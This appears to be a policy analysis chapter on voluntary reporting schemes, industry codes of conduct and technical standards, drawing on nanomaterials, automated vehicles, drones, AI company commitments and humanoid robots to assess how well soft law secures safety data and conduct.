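WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data*, a law firm's 2008 advice to its clients, clearly sets out the choice companies faced soon after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited them to report on nanomaterials. These are substances engineered at a scale of roughly 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre) or less, and they are used in sunscreens, paints, textiles and food. Their toxicity is hard to predict because they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance.

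WilmerHale thought the industry had good reason to cooperate, because solid data might convince EPA that existing laws were enough, while a poor response might lead to a more burdensome mandatory rule. Individual companies could also benefit, because customers might see participation as a sign of responsibility, and EPA's scientists would in effect review the companies' precautions informally.

Reporting took about 150 hours per material, by EPA's estimate, and carried legal risk. A submission might reveal that the company had been selling a new chemical without notifying EPA, or had failed to give EPA a worrying health study as the law required. Companies had asked EPA to be lenient about violations revealed this way, and EPA had refused. Its enforcement lawyers attended the last public meeting on the programme. WilmerHale advised companies to audit their own compliance before reporting.

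Most of the benefit therefore goes to the whole industry, including companies that report nothing, while the reporting company bears the burden. Companies with something to hide also have the most to lose by reporting. Suppose ten firms make a coating and two have studies showing that it damages rats' lungs. If those two don't report and six of the other eight do, the agency has data from 60% of the makers and no sign of a hazard.

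Economists have an argument for expecting the opposite. If customers assume the worst about any company that stays silent, the safest company will want to report, then the next safest, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by reporting. The argument holds only if customers can see who is silent, care about it, and trust what the others report. Even EPA had no complete list of which companies were making which nanomaterials.

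A company with an excellent safety record might also keep its data private, because rivals could learn from it how to do as well. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of automated-vehicle companies who work with crash and near-miss records. The employees regarded safety knowledge as a private asset that gives their company an edge. The records are expensive to prepare and reveal how a company trains and improves its software, and sharing them is contentious even between teams in the same firm. The sample is small, but the same explanation would apply equally to a robot maker that uses recordings of failed grasps to train its next model.

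### Nanomaterials in Britain and the United States

Britain tried voluntary reporting first, in September 2006, when the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (DEFRA) opened a two-year scheme for engineered nanomaterials. Bergeson's *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (2008) reported that by May 2008 the scheme had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from academia, with none in the latest quarter. DEFRA then helped to fund a telephone survey of selected companies and researchers, and offered advice by phone or a site visit to anyone willing to report. Two more submissions followed, bringing the total in the seventh quarterly report to eleven, nine of them from industry, according to CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009).

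EPA had a particular reason to want data. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA before it makes a new chemical, and EPA counts a chemical as new only if its molecular identity is new. Carbon nanotubes counted as new, so EPA could restrict their use or require gloves and respirators. But a 10-nanometre particle of a familiar pigment is legally the same chemical as the pigment in ordinary paint. This is an example of Bennett Moses's outdated factual assumption, because the law was written on the premise that the same molecule would pose much the same hazard at any size.

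EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary programme in June 2005 and launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program two and a half years later, in January 2008. That is slow for an instrument whose main attraction is speed. Under the Basic Program, EPA asked companies to submit existing information within six months. Under the In-Depth Program, it asked for volunteers to sponsor new tests. EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

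By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and seven more had promised to report. Four companies had joined the in-depth part, all with carbon nanotubes or other carbon nanoparticles. According to WilmerHale, EPA estimated that about 600 firms made or used nanomaterials and expected 25% to 50% of them, or 150 to 300 firms, to take part. The 29 participants were just under 5% of EPA's estimated total, and the seven promised reports would have raised this to 6%. Some participants were trade associations that represented several producers, so coverage may have been slightly better than the count suggests, but participation was still more than a hundred firms below EPA's lowest forecast.

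*EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, estimates that companies reported less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that were probably in commercial production. The estimate is based on EPA's own analysis, which began with a suppliers' catalogue of 2,084 entries. EPA removed those outside the programme's scope, along with nanotubes and other new chemicals, and merged duplicates, which left 1,332 materials. Companies had reported 106 materials by the cut-off date for the comparison, or about 8% of that number, and many of those 106 existed only in research laboratories. EPA also checked an inventory of consumer products and concluded that companies had not reported about 90% of the materials likely to be on sale.

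That percentage is less reliable than it looks because the catalogue mixed research samples with commercial goods, included foreign suppliers and listed different sizes of one substance separately. If one counts chemicals instead, companies had reported 28 (31%) of the 91 that EPA identified as probably in commercial use. The reports showed commercial production for only 15 of those 28. By any of these counts, EPA had no reports on most of the market.

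Most of the reports described a material's properties, its uses and the company's precautions, but very few included a study of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. EPA could not tell whether a participant had reported all of its materials or only some. Companies had marked much of the information as confidential, so outsiders could not check it. Some firms may have withheld studies, but many probably had none. If so, a law requiring them to hand over existing data would not have helped much. Somebody would have had to run the tests, and EPA acknowledged that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials.

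Even so, EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) concludes that the programme "can be considered successful". EPA had some good reasons for this. It had learned about uses and workplace precautions faster than it otherwise could have, and the reports covered 12 of the 14 materials that an international testing programme had chosen as representative. The submissions also helped EPA find several companies that should have filed notices for their nanotubes or fullerenes. This was the programme's clearest effect on conduct, and it was the risk that WilmerHale had described to its clients. The programme was useful as a first survey of an industry, but EPA had wanted a scientific basis for regulating, which required the hazard and exposure data that hardly anyone sent.

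### The eight years before a compulsory rule

In its interim report, EPA had already proposed to consider requiring reporting and testing. The voluntary programme was due to end in January 2010. EPA proposed a reporting rule in April 2015 and issued it in January 2017, eight years after the interim report. The rule took effect that August. It required companies that made or processed nanoscale forms of existing chemicals to report once what they knew or could reasonably find out about production, uses, exposure and health effects, but it did not require new tests.

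Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund who had sat on EPA's advisory committee, complained in 2009 that EPA had "squandered precious time". More than three years earlier, the committee had advised EPA to start on compulsory measures alongside the voluntary programme. He was right that EPA lost time by doing one after the other. But the voluntary phase, including its long preparation, took up less than five of the eleven and a half years between the first meeting and the rule. Most of the delay came afterwards, when EPA already knew that volunteers would not fill the gap, so faster soft law would not have prevented it.

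The 2017 rule also qualifies Marchant's 2021 remark that the United States had no hard law specific to nanotechnology. The rule is such a law, although it only requires reporting and does not limit exposure.

### France's compulsory register

France made reporting compulsory in 2013. Anyone who produces, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year must declare it to R-Nano, a register run by the French health and safety agency ANSES. In the first round, ANSES received 3,409 declarations from 933 declarants, according to the Food Packaging Forum. That is 32 times as many declarants as EPA had volunteers, though France has only about a fifth of the US population. The comparison slightly overstates the gap because many of the declarants were distributors or importers who had not made the material, but the gap is far too large for definitions alone to explain.

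In the first round, companies made nearly one in five declarations by mistake, and 2,776 remained after ANSES removed these. Between 2013 and 2017, the register received about 52,000 reports, an average of more than 10,000 a year.

ANSES then examined the reports. According to its *Nanomaterials* (2020), 90% of the data characterising the materials, such as particle size, surface area and surface charge, were unusable. Only 10% of the reports gave correct information on how people used the material. Toxicologists need both kinds of data to estimate who might inhale which materials. The register was therefore a poor guide to the risk, although it showed that over 400,000 tonnes of nanomaterials entered the French market each year and roughly which companies handled them.

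ANSES put much of the blame on exemptions the authorities initially granted to make declaring easier. It recommended ending them and considering a system to verify the entries, which suggests that nobody had been checking the entries properly. Confidentiality rules also kept some health agencies from using the data. Companies had to submit a form, but without checks they had little reason to measure their particles carefully.

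French law therefore achieved the coverage that DEFRA and EPA had failed to get, but it didn't produce good data. The same thing has happened with vehicles. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) says the reports that Massachusetts requires from companies testing automated cars are written paragraphs in no common format. They leave out the number of cars and the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. The cars record enormous amounts of precise data, but the state does not ask for it.

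### Self-assessments for automated vehicles

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, published guidance listing 12 safety areas, including cybersecurity, data recording and what the vehicle does when its system fails. It invited companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment explaining how they dealt with each area. Companies choose their own format and need not reveal trade secrets. NHTSA links to the assessments from an index but does not evaluate them.

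Companies were slow to publish safety self-assessments. In early 2018, Consumer Watchdog complained in *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that only Waymo had produced one. NHTSA tried to encourage publication and publicly praised the companies that had published, which then numbered twelve. Later counts come from the journalist Tom Krisher, FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

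| Date | Companies that had published | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 1 | 49 holders of California test permits | 2% |
| Late 2019 | 16 | 62 holders of California test permits | 26% |
| 2020 | 23 | 66 holders of California test permits | 35% |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 companies known to NHTSA | 46% |

The last row uses a different list, from which NHTSA had removed companies that no longer operated in the country, so the trend is only approximate. Even a quarter is far more than EPA achieved, although NHTSA was asking for more work. NHTSA estimates that a self-assessment takes about 600 hours and costs roughly $70,000 in labour. Companies were probably more willing to take part because a self-assessment can double as advertising. The company writes it for the public and decides what to include, and the format does not require it to admit a failure.

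By August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Nuro and Apple, which gave up its car project in 2024. NHTSA had removed nine others, among them Uber and Lyft, because their links no longer worked. BMW and Bosch had published assessments but appeared in neither group.

Several companies with vehicles on the road are also missing from NHTSA's index. In February 2026 the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) named 16 operators that had filed plans to help police and fire crews deal with their vehicles. Eleven of them are on the index. The other five are Tesla, Avride, Gatik, International Transport Engineering and Moia, although Moia's parent company, Volkswagen, is listed. The gap looks larger by number of vehicles. Waymo had registered 577 automated vehicles in Texas by late May and Tesla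 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026), while Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' are not crashing because they are not running* gives Avride 317. Tesla and Avride together had 38% of these 936 vehicles. Not all of the vehicles were in use, and Tesla in particular was running fewer than it had registered.

Unlike with nanomaterials, anyone can check the index to see which companies have not reported. This doesn't seem to have put much pressure on Tesla or Avride, probably because few passengers have heard of the index.

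The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, gave the self-assessments their harshest review after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* finds that they have "a very limited benefit" and that many lack meaningful safety or technical information. NTSB investigator Ensar Becic said that some were detailed and technical while others were "marketing brochures". He also said that the guidance has no metrics for deciding whether a company has met its safety goals. NHTSA issued its invitation before most automated vehicles carried paying passengers, so the lag was short on paper, but the guidance only lists topics and does not yet give engineers a norm to test against.

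The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* is more favourable, saying that the assessments have generally become more informative over time and rating BMW's among the most thorough. New entrants may well be learning from earlier documents, which would be a benefit of publishing them. But as of October 2024, NHTSA knew of no company among the 27 that had updated its full assessment, though two had added an appendix. Readers can therefore learn little from a 2018 assessment about the software that the same company runs now.

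The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments before testing and evaluate them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, wanted companies to say how they would publish crash and mileage data so that outsiders could check their claims. NHTSA replied in 2025 that such changes went beyond the renewal it was seeking, and left the contents unchanged. It also reported that some states may consider the assessments when they issue permits and that states use them to brief police and emergency crews. These are modest practical uses, but there is no good evidence that self-assessments have changed how companies design or test their vehicles.

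### The AV TEST database

In June 2020 NHTSA added a second voluntary scheme, AV TEST, in which companies and states supply information for a public online map of automated-vehicle testing. Trucking Dive reported that it started with nine companies and eight states. Cathy Chase, who led the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the reliance on volunteers "a recipe for disaster". NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Expansion of AV TEST Initiative* reported 52 companies, governments and associations when the pilot became a full programme. VentureBeat (2021) reported that Tesla, Baidu, Pony.ai and Amazon were among the companies that had declined to supply data. By mid-2023 the scheme had 19 states and 38 other participants.

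Participants spend only about four hours a month on the scheme and provide correspondingly little information. The map shows a test's location, the number of vehicles and perhaps a photograph. When the scheme began, NHTSA promised "safety-related information". Three years later the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truck drivers, asked NHTSA to make the reporting of safety data compulsory. NHTSA refused, as FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory* describes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) explains that the scheme was meant to give the public high-level information, and that data for evaluating safety was outside its scope. The agency also conceded that entries can become outdated because a company may not report that a test has ended, though its staff do look for such entries.

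AV TEST may reassure residents who keep seeing a driverless car pass their house, but NHTSA cannot use it to determine whether the car is safe. NHTSA had already made crash reporting mandatory with an order in 2021. Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies share little beyond what the rules require, and that the datasets they do release mostly show ordinary driving.

### A scheme for robots

No reporting scheme as prominent as these seems to exist for robots at the end of 2026, although a smaller national one might. In the United States, it isn't clear which agency would run one. The workplace-safety regulator oversees humanoids in warehouses and the consumer-product regulator oversees those in home kitchens, but the same model of robot could be used in both places.

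The concentration of the market would make a regulator's job easier than EPA's. AgiBot and Unitree ship more than half of the world's humanoids, so a regulator could cover most new machines by persuading a handful of makers. But those makers are Chinese. China's authorities could press them to take part, whereas an American or European agency would have little leverage because most of their customers are elsewhere. Makers also don't learn of every incident right away. If a robot knocks over a visitor in an amusement park, the park may know long before the maker does, and the businesses that use robots are as scattered as EPA's 600 firms.

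A regulator could still ask makers for things they can count: how many robots they have placed in each kind of setting, how many hours the robots ran, how much of that time a remote operator was in control, and how often a robot fell or struck someone. France's experience suggests that the regulator should fix the units and definitions before the first report comes in and check a sample of the answers against the robots' logs. Makers would also need to name the model version their robots were running and report again when it changed, which vehicle companies have rarely done with their self-assessments.

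None of this gives a company with a bad record a reason to take part. American aviation has dealt with that problem better than EPA did. Since the 1970s, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A robot scheme could copy this by sending reports to a university or laboratory instead of the regulator. It would work better for near misses than for serious injuries, because an injured person has a claim to the facts. Without such protection, the first volunteers would probably be companies like Agility, which keeps its robots in logistics sites and already submits to outside checks. The regulator would then learn least about the robots that work among the public.

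## Industry codes of conduct and public pledges

A company that adopts a code of conduct promises to behave in a certain way, whereas under a reporting scheme it only discloses what it knows. Usually a trade association writes the promises and makes them a condition of membership, but a government may broker them, or a few companies may publish them in an open letter. Breaking a promise can have legal consequences, but the code itself relies on customers, investors and other members thinking less of a company that does so. The association may also expel the company.

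Companies accept industry codes because they share a reputation. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe. The public could easily come to see humanoid makers the same way. If a robot falls on a child in a shopping centre, the accident could hurt every maker's reputation, because few of the other shoppers will check which company made it.

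A shared reputation also gives companies reasons to cheat. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three problems. The worst companies may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection). Members may sign but not comply (moral hazard). Companies that never join still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding). All three get worse when outsiders cannot see what a company does, or when a pledge is too vague for anyone to identify a breach. A company can also drop its pledge when keeping it becomes expensive.

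### Responsible Care

The best-studied code is Responsible Care, which the main trade association of the US chemical industry adopted in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

The codes specified what companies had to organise but not what they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply with a trivial reduction. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a membership but had never done so for poor performance when King and Lenox (2000) published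 *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, partly because competition law limits how far rival companies may punish one another.

King and Lenox could test the code because US law already made factories report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and the rest served as the comparison group. The analysis had three main steps:

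1. They weighted each chemical by how small a spill the government required companies to report. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score was its actual emissions minus that estimate, so a positive score meant it was dirtier than its peers.
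3. They averaged the scores across each company's facilities and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Members were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and they improved more slowly. But when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the effect of membership on improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. The industry's weighted emissions fell by almost half over the decade, so an association that looked only at its own members could have credited the code with the drop.

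Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. They studied 3,278 plants over a longer period and used a statistical method meant to correct for companies choosing whether to join.

But the same economists found that the code probably prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year per 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

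A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies therefore have good reason to follow a trade association's advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. By that reasoning, a robot code might work quite well at preventing falls that break an expensive machine, but less well at limiting how cameras record passers-by.

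Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, with disappointing results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents, although accidents are rare enough for a study to miss a modest improvement. The certifiers mainly checked management systems, and an auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme even if the company has reduced its waste very little.

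The code did help the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the code began, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. This protection was one of the association's aims, but it also weakened the pressure that was supposed to make members behave.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's self-regulation with that of the American nuclear industry, where the operators' institute inspects members' plants. The institute has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the programme highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The regulator's involvement may not fully explain that success, because the nuclear programme also had fewer members than the chemical industry's, and they competed less with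 each other.

### The nanotechnology codes

In June 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) published a framework for judging whether a nanomaterial was safe enough to use. A company would describe the material, profile its hazards and likely exposures from manufacture to disposal, evaluate the risks, choose precautions, record its decision and review it as new evidence arrived. Where data was missing, the company would assume a reasonable worst case. The framework was far more usable than a statement of principles. DuPont tried it on three materials and adopted it for its own work.

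Unions and environmental groups had rejected the draft that April, partly because they feared that a voluntary scheme would delay binding rules. The framework had no membership, auditor or register of users, so its use beyond DuPont is largely unknown. EPA's voluntary programme, which began seven months later, received very few toxicity studies, so probably few companies were doing the full analysis.

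The European Commission's February 2008 nanotechnology code covered research rather than products. The Commission set out seven principles, including precaution, sustainability and accountability, and asked EU governments to encourage universities, funders and companies to adopt them. Under the code, researchers were to avoid putting nano-objects into food, toys or cosmetics until long-term safety studies were available. They were also to remain accountable for their work's effects on future generations, which many scientists thought unreasonable because they could hardly foresee how others would use a discovery.

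The code relied on governments and funders to give it force, and few did. NanoCode, an EU-funded project that surveyed researchers and companies a few years later, found that awareness of the code was low. Ease of revision is supposed to be an advantage of soft law, and the Commission had planned to revise the text every two years. It consulted on a revision but lost interest and never published a new version.

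### Drone privacy practices

In February 2015 President Obama told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to bring companies and campaigners together to agree on privacy practices for drones. They reached agreement on 18 May 2016. The process took 13 months, according to a law firm's summary, *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process*, and was quick compared with the rulemaking on nanomaterials.

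NTIA's *Voluntary Best Practices for UAS Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability* says that drone operators should make a "reasonable effort" to warn people before recording them, to avoid flying over private property without consent, and to avoid keeping personal data longer than necessary. What counts as reasonable depends largely on the operator's circumstances. The document states that it is not meant to serve as a legal standard of care or a template for legislation, and its appendix for hobbyists tells them that "[n]o one is forcing you to obey them."

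NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process* lists 21 supporters, among them Amazon, Intel and X, the research company formerly called Google X. Several other supporters represented news organisations, which the practices almost entirely exempt. DJI, the Chinese company that made most of the small drones sold in the United States, was not on the list and joined a separate statement with other manufacturers and hobbyists. Three civil-liberties groups wanted stronger protections, according to the ACLU's *Letter from Privacy Groups to Participants in the NTIA Multi-Stakeholder Process* (2016). The agreement included no reporting or audit, so no one can tell how many drone operators followed it.

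### DJI's flight restrictions

DJI had meanwhile built geofencing into its drones, starting in 2013, when there were few formal rules for consumer drones. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of sensitive places such as airports and prisons. By default, the version that Fortune (2015) described would not enter or take off in those areas, although users with verified accounts could unlock some of them. The restriction applied to every customer who flew an up-to-date drone, including those who had never read a code of conduct.

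Field data suggests that geofencing worked when it blocked flights but not when it only warned pilots. Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, detected 258 flights by DJI drones in Tampa, Florida, over 19 days. None was in a Restricted Zone, where the drone would not fly, and only two were in zones that a pilot could unlock. But 129 were in Enhanced Warning Zones, where pilots only had to acknowledge a warning before continuing. The study can't show how many pilots would have entered the Restricted Zones without the block. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports that a similar study at Daytona Beach also found geofencing fairly ineffective unless it restricted the flight.

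DJI then replaced the blocks with warnings. It announced the change for Britain and nine other European countries on 4 January 2024 (DJI, 2024). On 13 January 2025, Restricted Zones in the United States became Enhanced Warning Zones, the type in which half of the Tampa flights had taken place. DJI extended the change to all remaining countries from 17 November 2025 (DJI, 2025).

The company had reasonable arguments. DJI's *GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool* explains that a pilot with instant official permission still had to wait for DJI's staff to unlock the drone, which could delay rescue services. DJI's maps also did not always match the government's. Regulators had not made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade, choosing instead to hold the operator responsible and to require drones to broadcast an identifying signal, which helps to find an offender but doesn't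 stop the flight.

DJI denied any political motive. AOPA, an American pilots' association, noted that the US announcement came ten days after the Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones, and that this "invited skepticism". The announcement also came within days of a collision between a DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft in California, although AOPA thought geofencing might have made no difference there.

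It is unclear whether the change has caused harm. DJI said it had seen no evidence of increased risk in Europe. A study for the US aviation regulator, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), warned of more incursions into protected airspace, but its flight data ends in November 2024, before the American change. The public had been relying on a safeguard that one company could remove with a software update, and a robot maker could remove a voluntary speed limit in the same way.

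### Promises by AI developers

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models (have people attack them to find dangerous behaviour), to protect the files containing their models from theft, and to publish what the models could and could not do. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company with weaker models could sign it without taking on any obligations.

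The White House set up no system for monitoring the results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses them by dividing the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. The average for protecting model files was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

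These scores measure published evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. They also don't show what the commitments changed. The six members of an industry safety group averaged 74%, against 41% for the others, but they may already have been more careful before making the commitments. The scoring was also generous in places, giving full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio to companies that made neither. Even so, a signature was clearly a poor guide to whether outsiders could confirm that a company had kept its promises.

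Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act already imposes the underlying duties on every company that supplies such models in the EU. The code is a recognised way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both are still bound by the Act. The code therefore solves the free-rider problem that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could not. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to say whether they change conduct.

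The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers limited protection to people near robots. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The code may therefore cover a language model that plans a robot's tasks but not a vision-language-action model that outputs only movements. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The chapter names four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists the ability to control physical systems as something that could contribute to a large-scale risk, but it was not drafted to address harms to individuals, such as a robot handing a child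 a knife.

AI companies' own safety frameworks have much the same gap. The versions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that could speed up AI research or escape human control. None sets a limit for injuries by robots. Google DeepMind, which develops models for robots, does test whether they recognise physically dangerous instructions, but outside that framework. The White House commitments came closer to covering robots, because they listed the capacity to control physical systems among the risks that companies agreed to red-team. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red-teaming covered every risk on the list.

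### The robot makers' pledge

Robot makers' best-known joint promise is an open letter about weapons, published on 6 October 2022 by Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The Robot Report noted that videos had been circulating of robots with guns attached, some of them the signatories' own products. In the letter, reproduced in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), the signatories promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and said "we will not support others to do so". They also said they would review customers' plans and explore features that could prevent misuse, according to TweakTown's *Boston Dynamics, other companies say robots should not be weaponized*.

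The central promise is clearer than most of Responsible Care. If Boston Dynamics sold a robot with a rifle on it, everyone would recognise the breach. The promise not to support others in arming robots is harder to apply. Selling spare parts to an army that arms its robots may or may not count as support. Open Robotics, which described a year of discussion with the other signatories in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), maintains widely used robot software that anyone can download for free, so it has no customer list to review.

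The letter created no auditor, reporting duty or complaints procedure. The main check is journalists and hobbyists who recognise robots in videos, but they cannot tell how the owner got the machine. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military. It may have kept its pledge in this case, since its robots are on general sale and a buyer could have added the gun later.

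There is no well-documented case of a signatory selling an armed robot. That is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because the signatories sold mainly to civilian customers and may never have planned to sell armed robots. Companies that wanted the business didn't sign. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, sells to the US and allied governments. In remarks reposted on cur.at, its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said that "we're not going to dictate" how they use the machines. Within two months of the letter, Michigan Tech had updated its page with news of a Chinese company's robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be delivered by drone.

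Unitree's signature extends the pledge to more humanoid robots than any other signatory's, since only AgiBot ships more of them. AgiBot, UBTECH and Galbot were not among the six original signatories. For people who meet robots in shops and amusement parks, weapons are a much smaller concern than falls and collisions, which the pledge does not mention.

In July 2024 five Shanghai industry organisations published broad guidelines asking makers of humanoid robots to protect human safety and dignity, warn users of risks and prepare for emergencies. These are reasonable aims, but an engineer could not test a robot against them. A more useful code would commit makers to report falls and collisions in a form that outsiders can check, and to tell customers before loosening a safety limit.

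## Consensus technical standards

Under the Shanghai guidelines, makers of humanoid robots should protect human safety. A technical standard can be more specific, setting how hard a robot may press on a person's hand and how to measure the force. Consensus standards are technical documents that experts from industry, government and elsewhere agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Companies don't have to follow them unless a law adopts them, but many industrial customers insist on them. Of all soft law, consensus standards come closest to giving engineers a usable safety norm, but they can take as long to write as regulations, even though soft law is supposed to be faster.

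### How ISO writes a standard

The committee responsible for robots is ISO/TC 299. Countries that commit to its work, known as participating members, have more say than the rest. ISO describes six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Somebody proposes a standard and explains the need for it | A majority of the committee's participating members, at least five of which must nominate experts | 3-month vote |
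| Working draft | A working group writes and rewrites the text | The experts, who act as individuals and not as national delegates | No fixed time |
| Committee draft | Participating members send comments, and the group revises | The committee, once it reaches consensus | About 2 months a round |
| Enquiry draft | All ISO members comment and vote | Two-thirds of participating members must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against | 3-month vote, plus translation |
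| Final draft | Members vote yes or no | The same majorities | 2-month vote |
| Publication | ISO's secretariat publishes the text | No vote | A few weeks |

A committee can skip some steps, such as the committee draft, which ISO (2020) makes optional. ISO also offers tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, counted from the approval of the proposal, and a project that misses its deadlines risks cancellation. Experts have about two years to produce an enquiry draft on the 36-month track and about one year on the 24-month track. The remaining steps take roughly a year on both, so a committee saves time mainly by agreeing on a draft sooner.

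### Why agreement takes so long

Consensus at ISO means that no important party has a sustained objection on a substantial issue, even if support isn't unanimous. The committee has to try to resolve such objections before it moves on. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II* explains to Norwegian delegates that a country that votes no must give technical reasons, which somebody then has to address. Most of the experts who draft the standards have other jobs. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting, describes meetings of several days at which engineers debate the wording in detail, with smaller groups working on open questions in between.

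The revision of the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to Packaging World's *Top 10 Articles of 2025, #9*. ISO's slowest track allows less than half that time. ISO published an edition of the standard's first part in July 2011, marked it for revision in May 2017, and published the replacement in February 2025, almost 14 years after the earlier edition.

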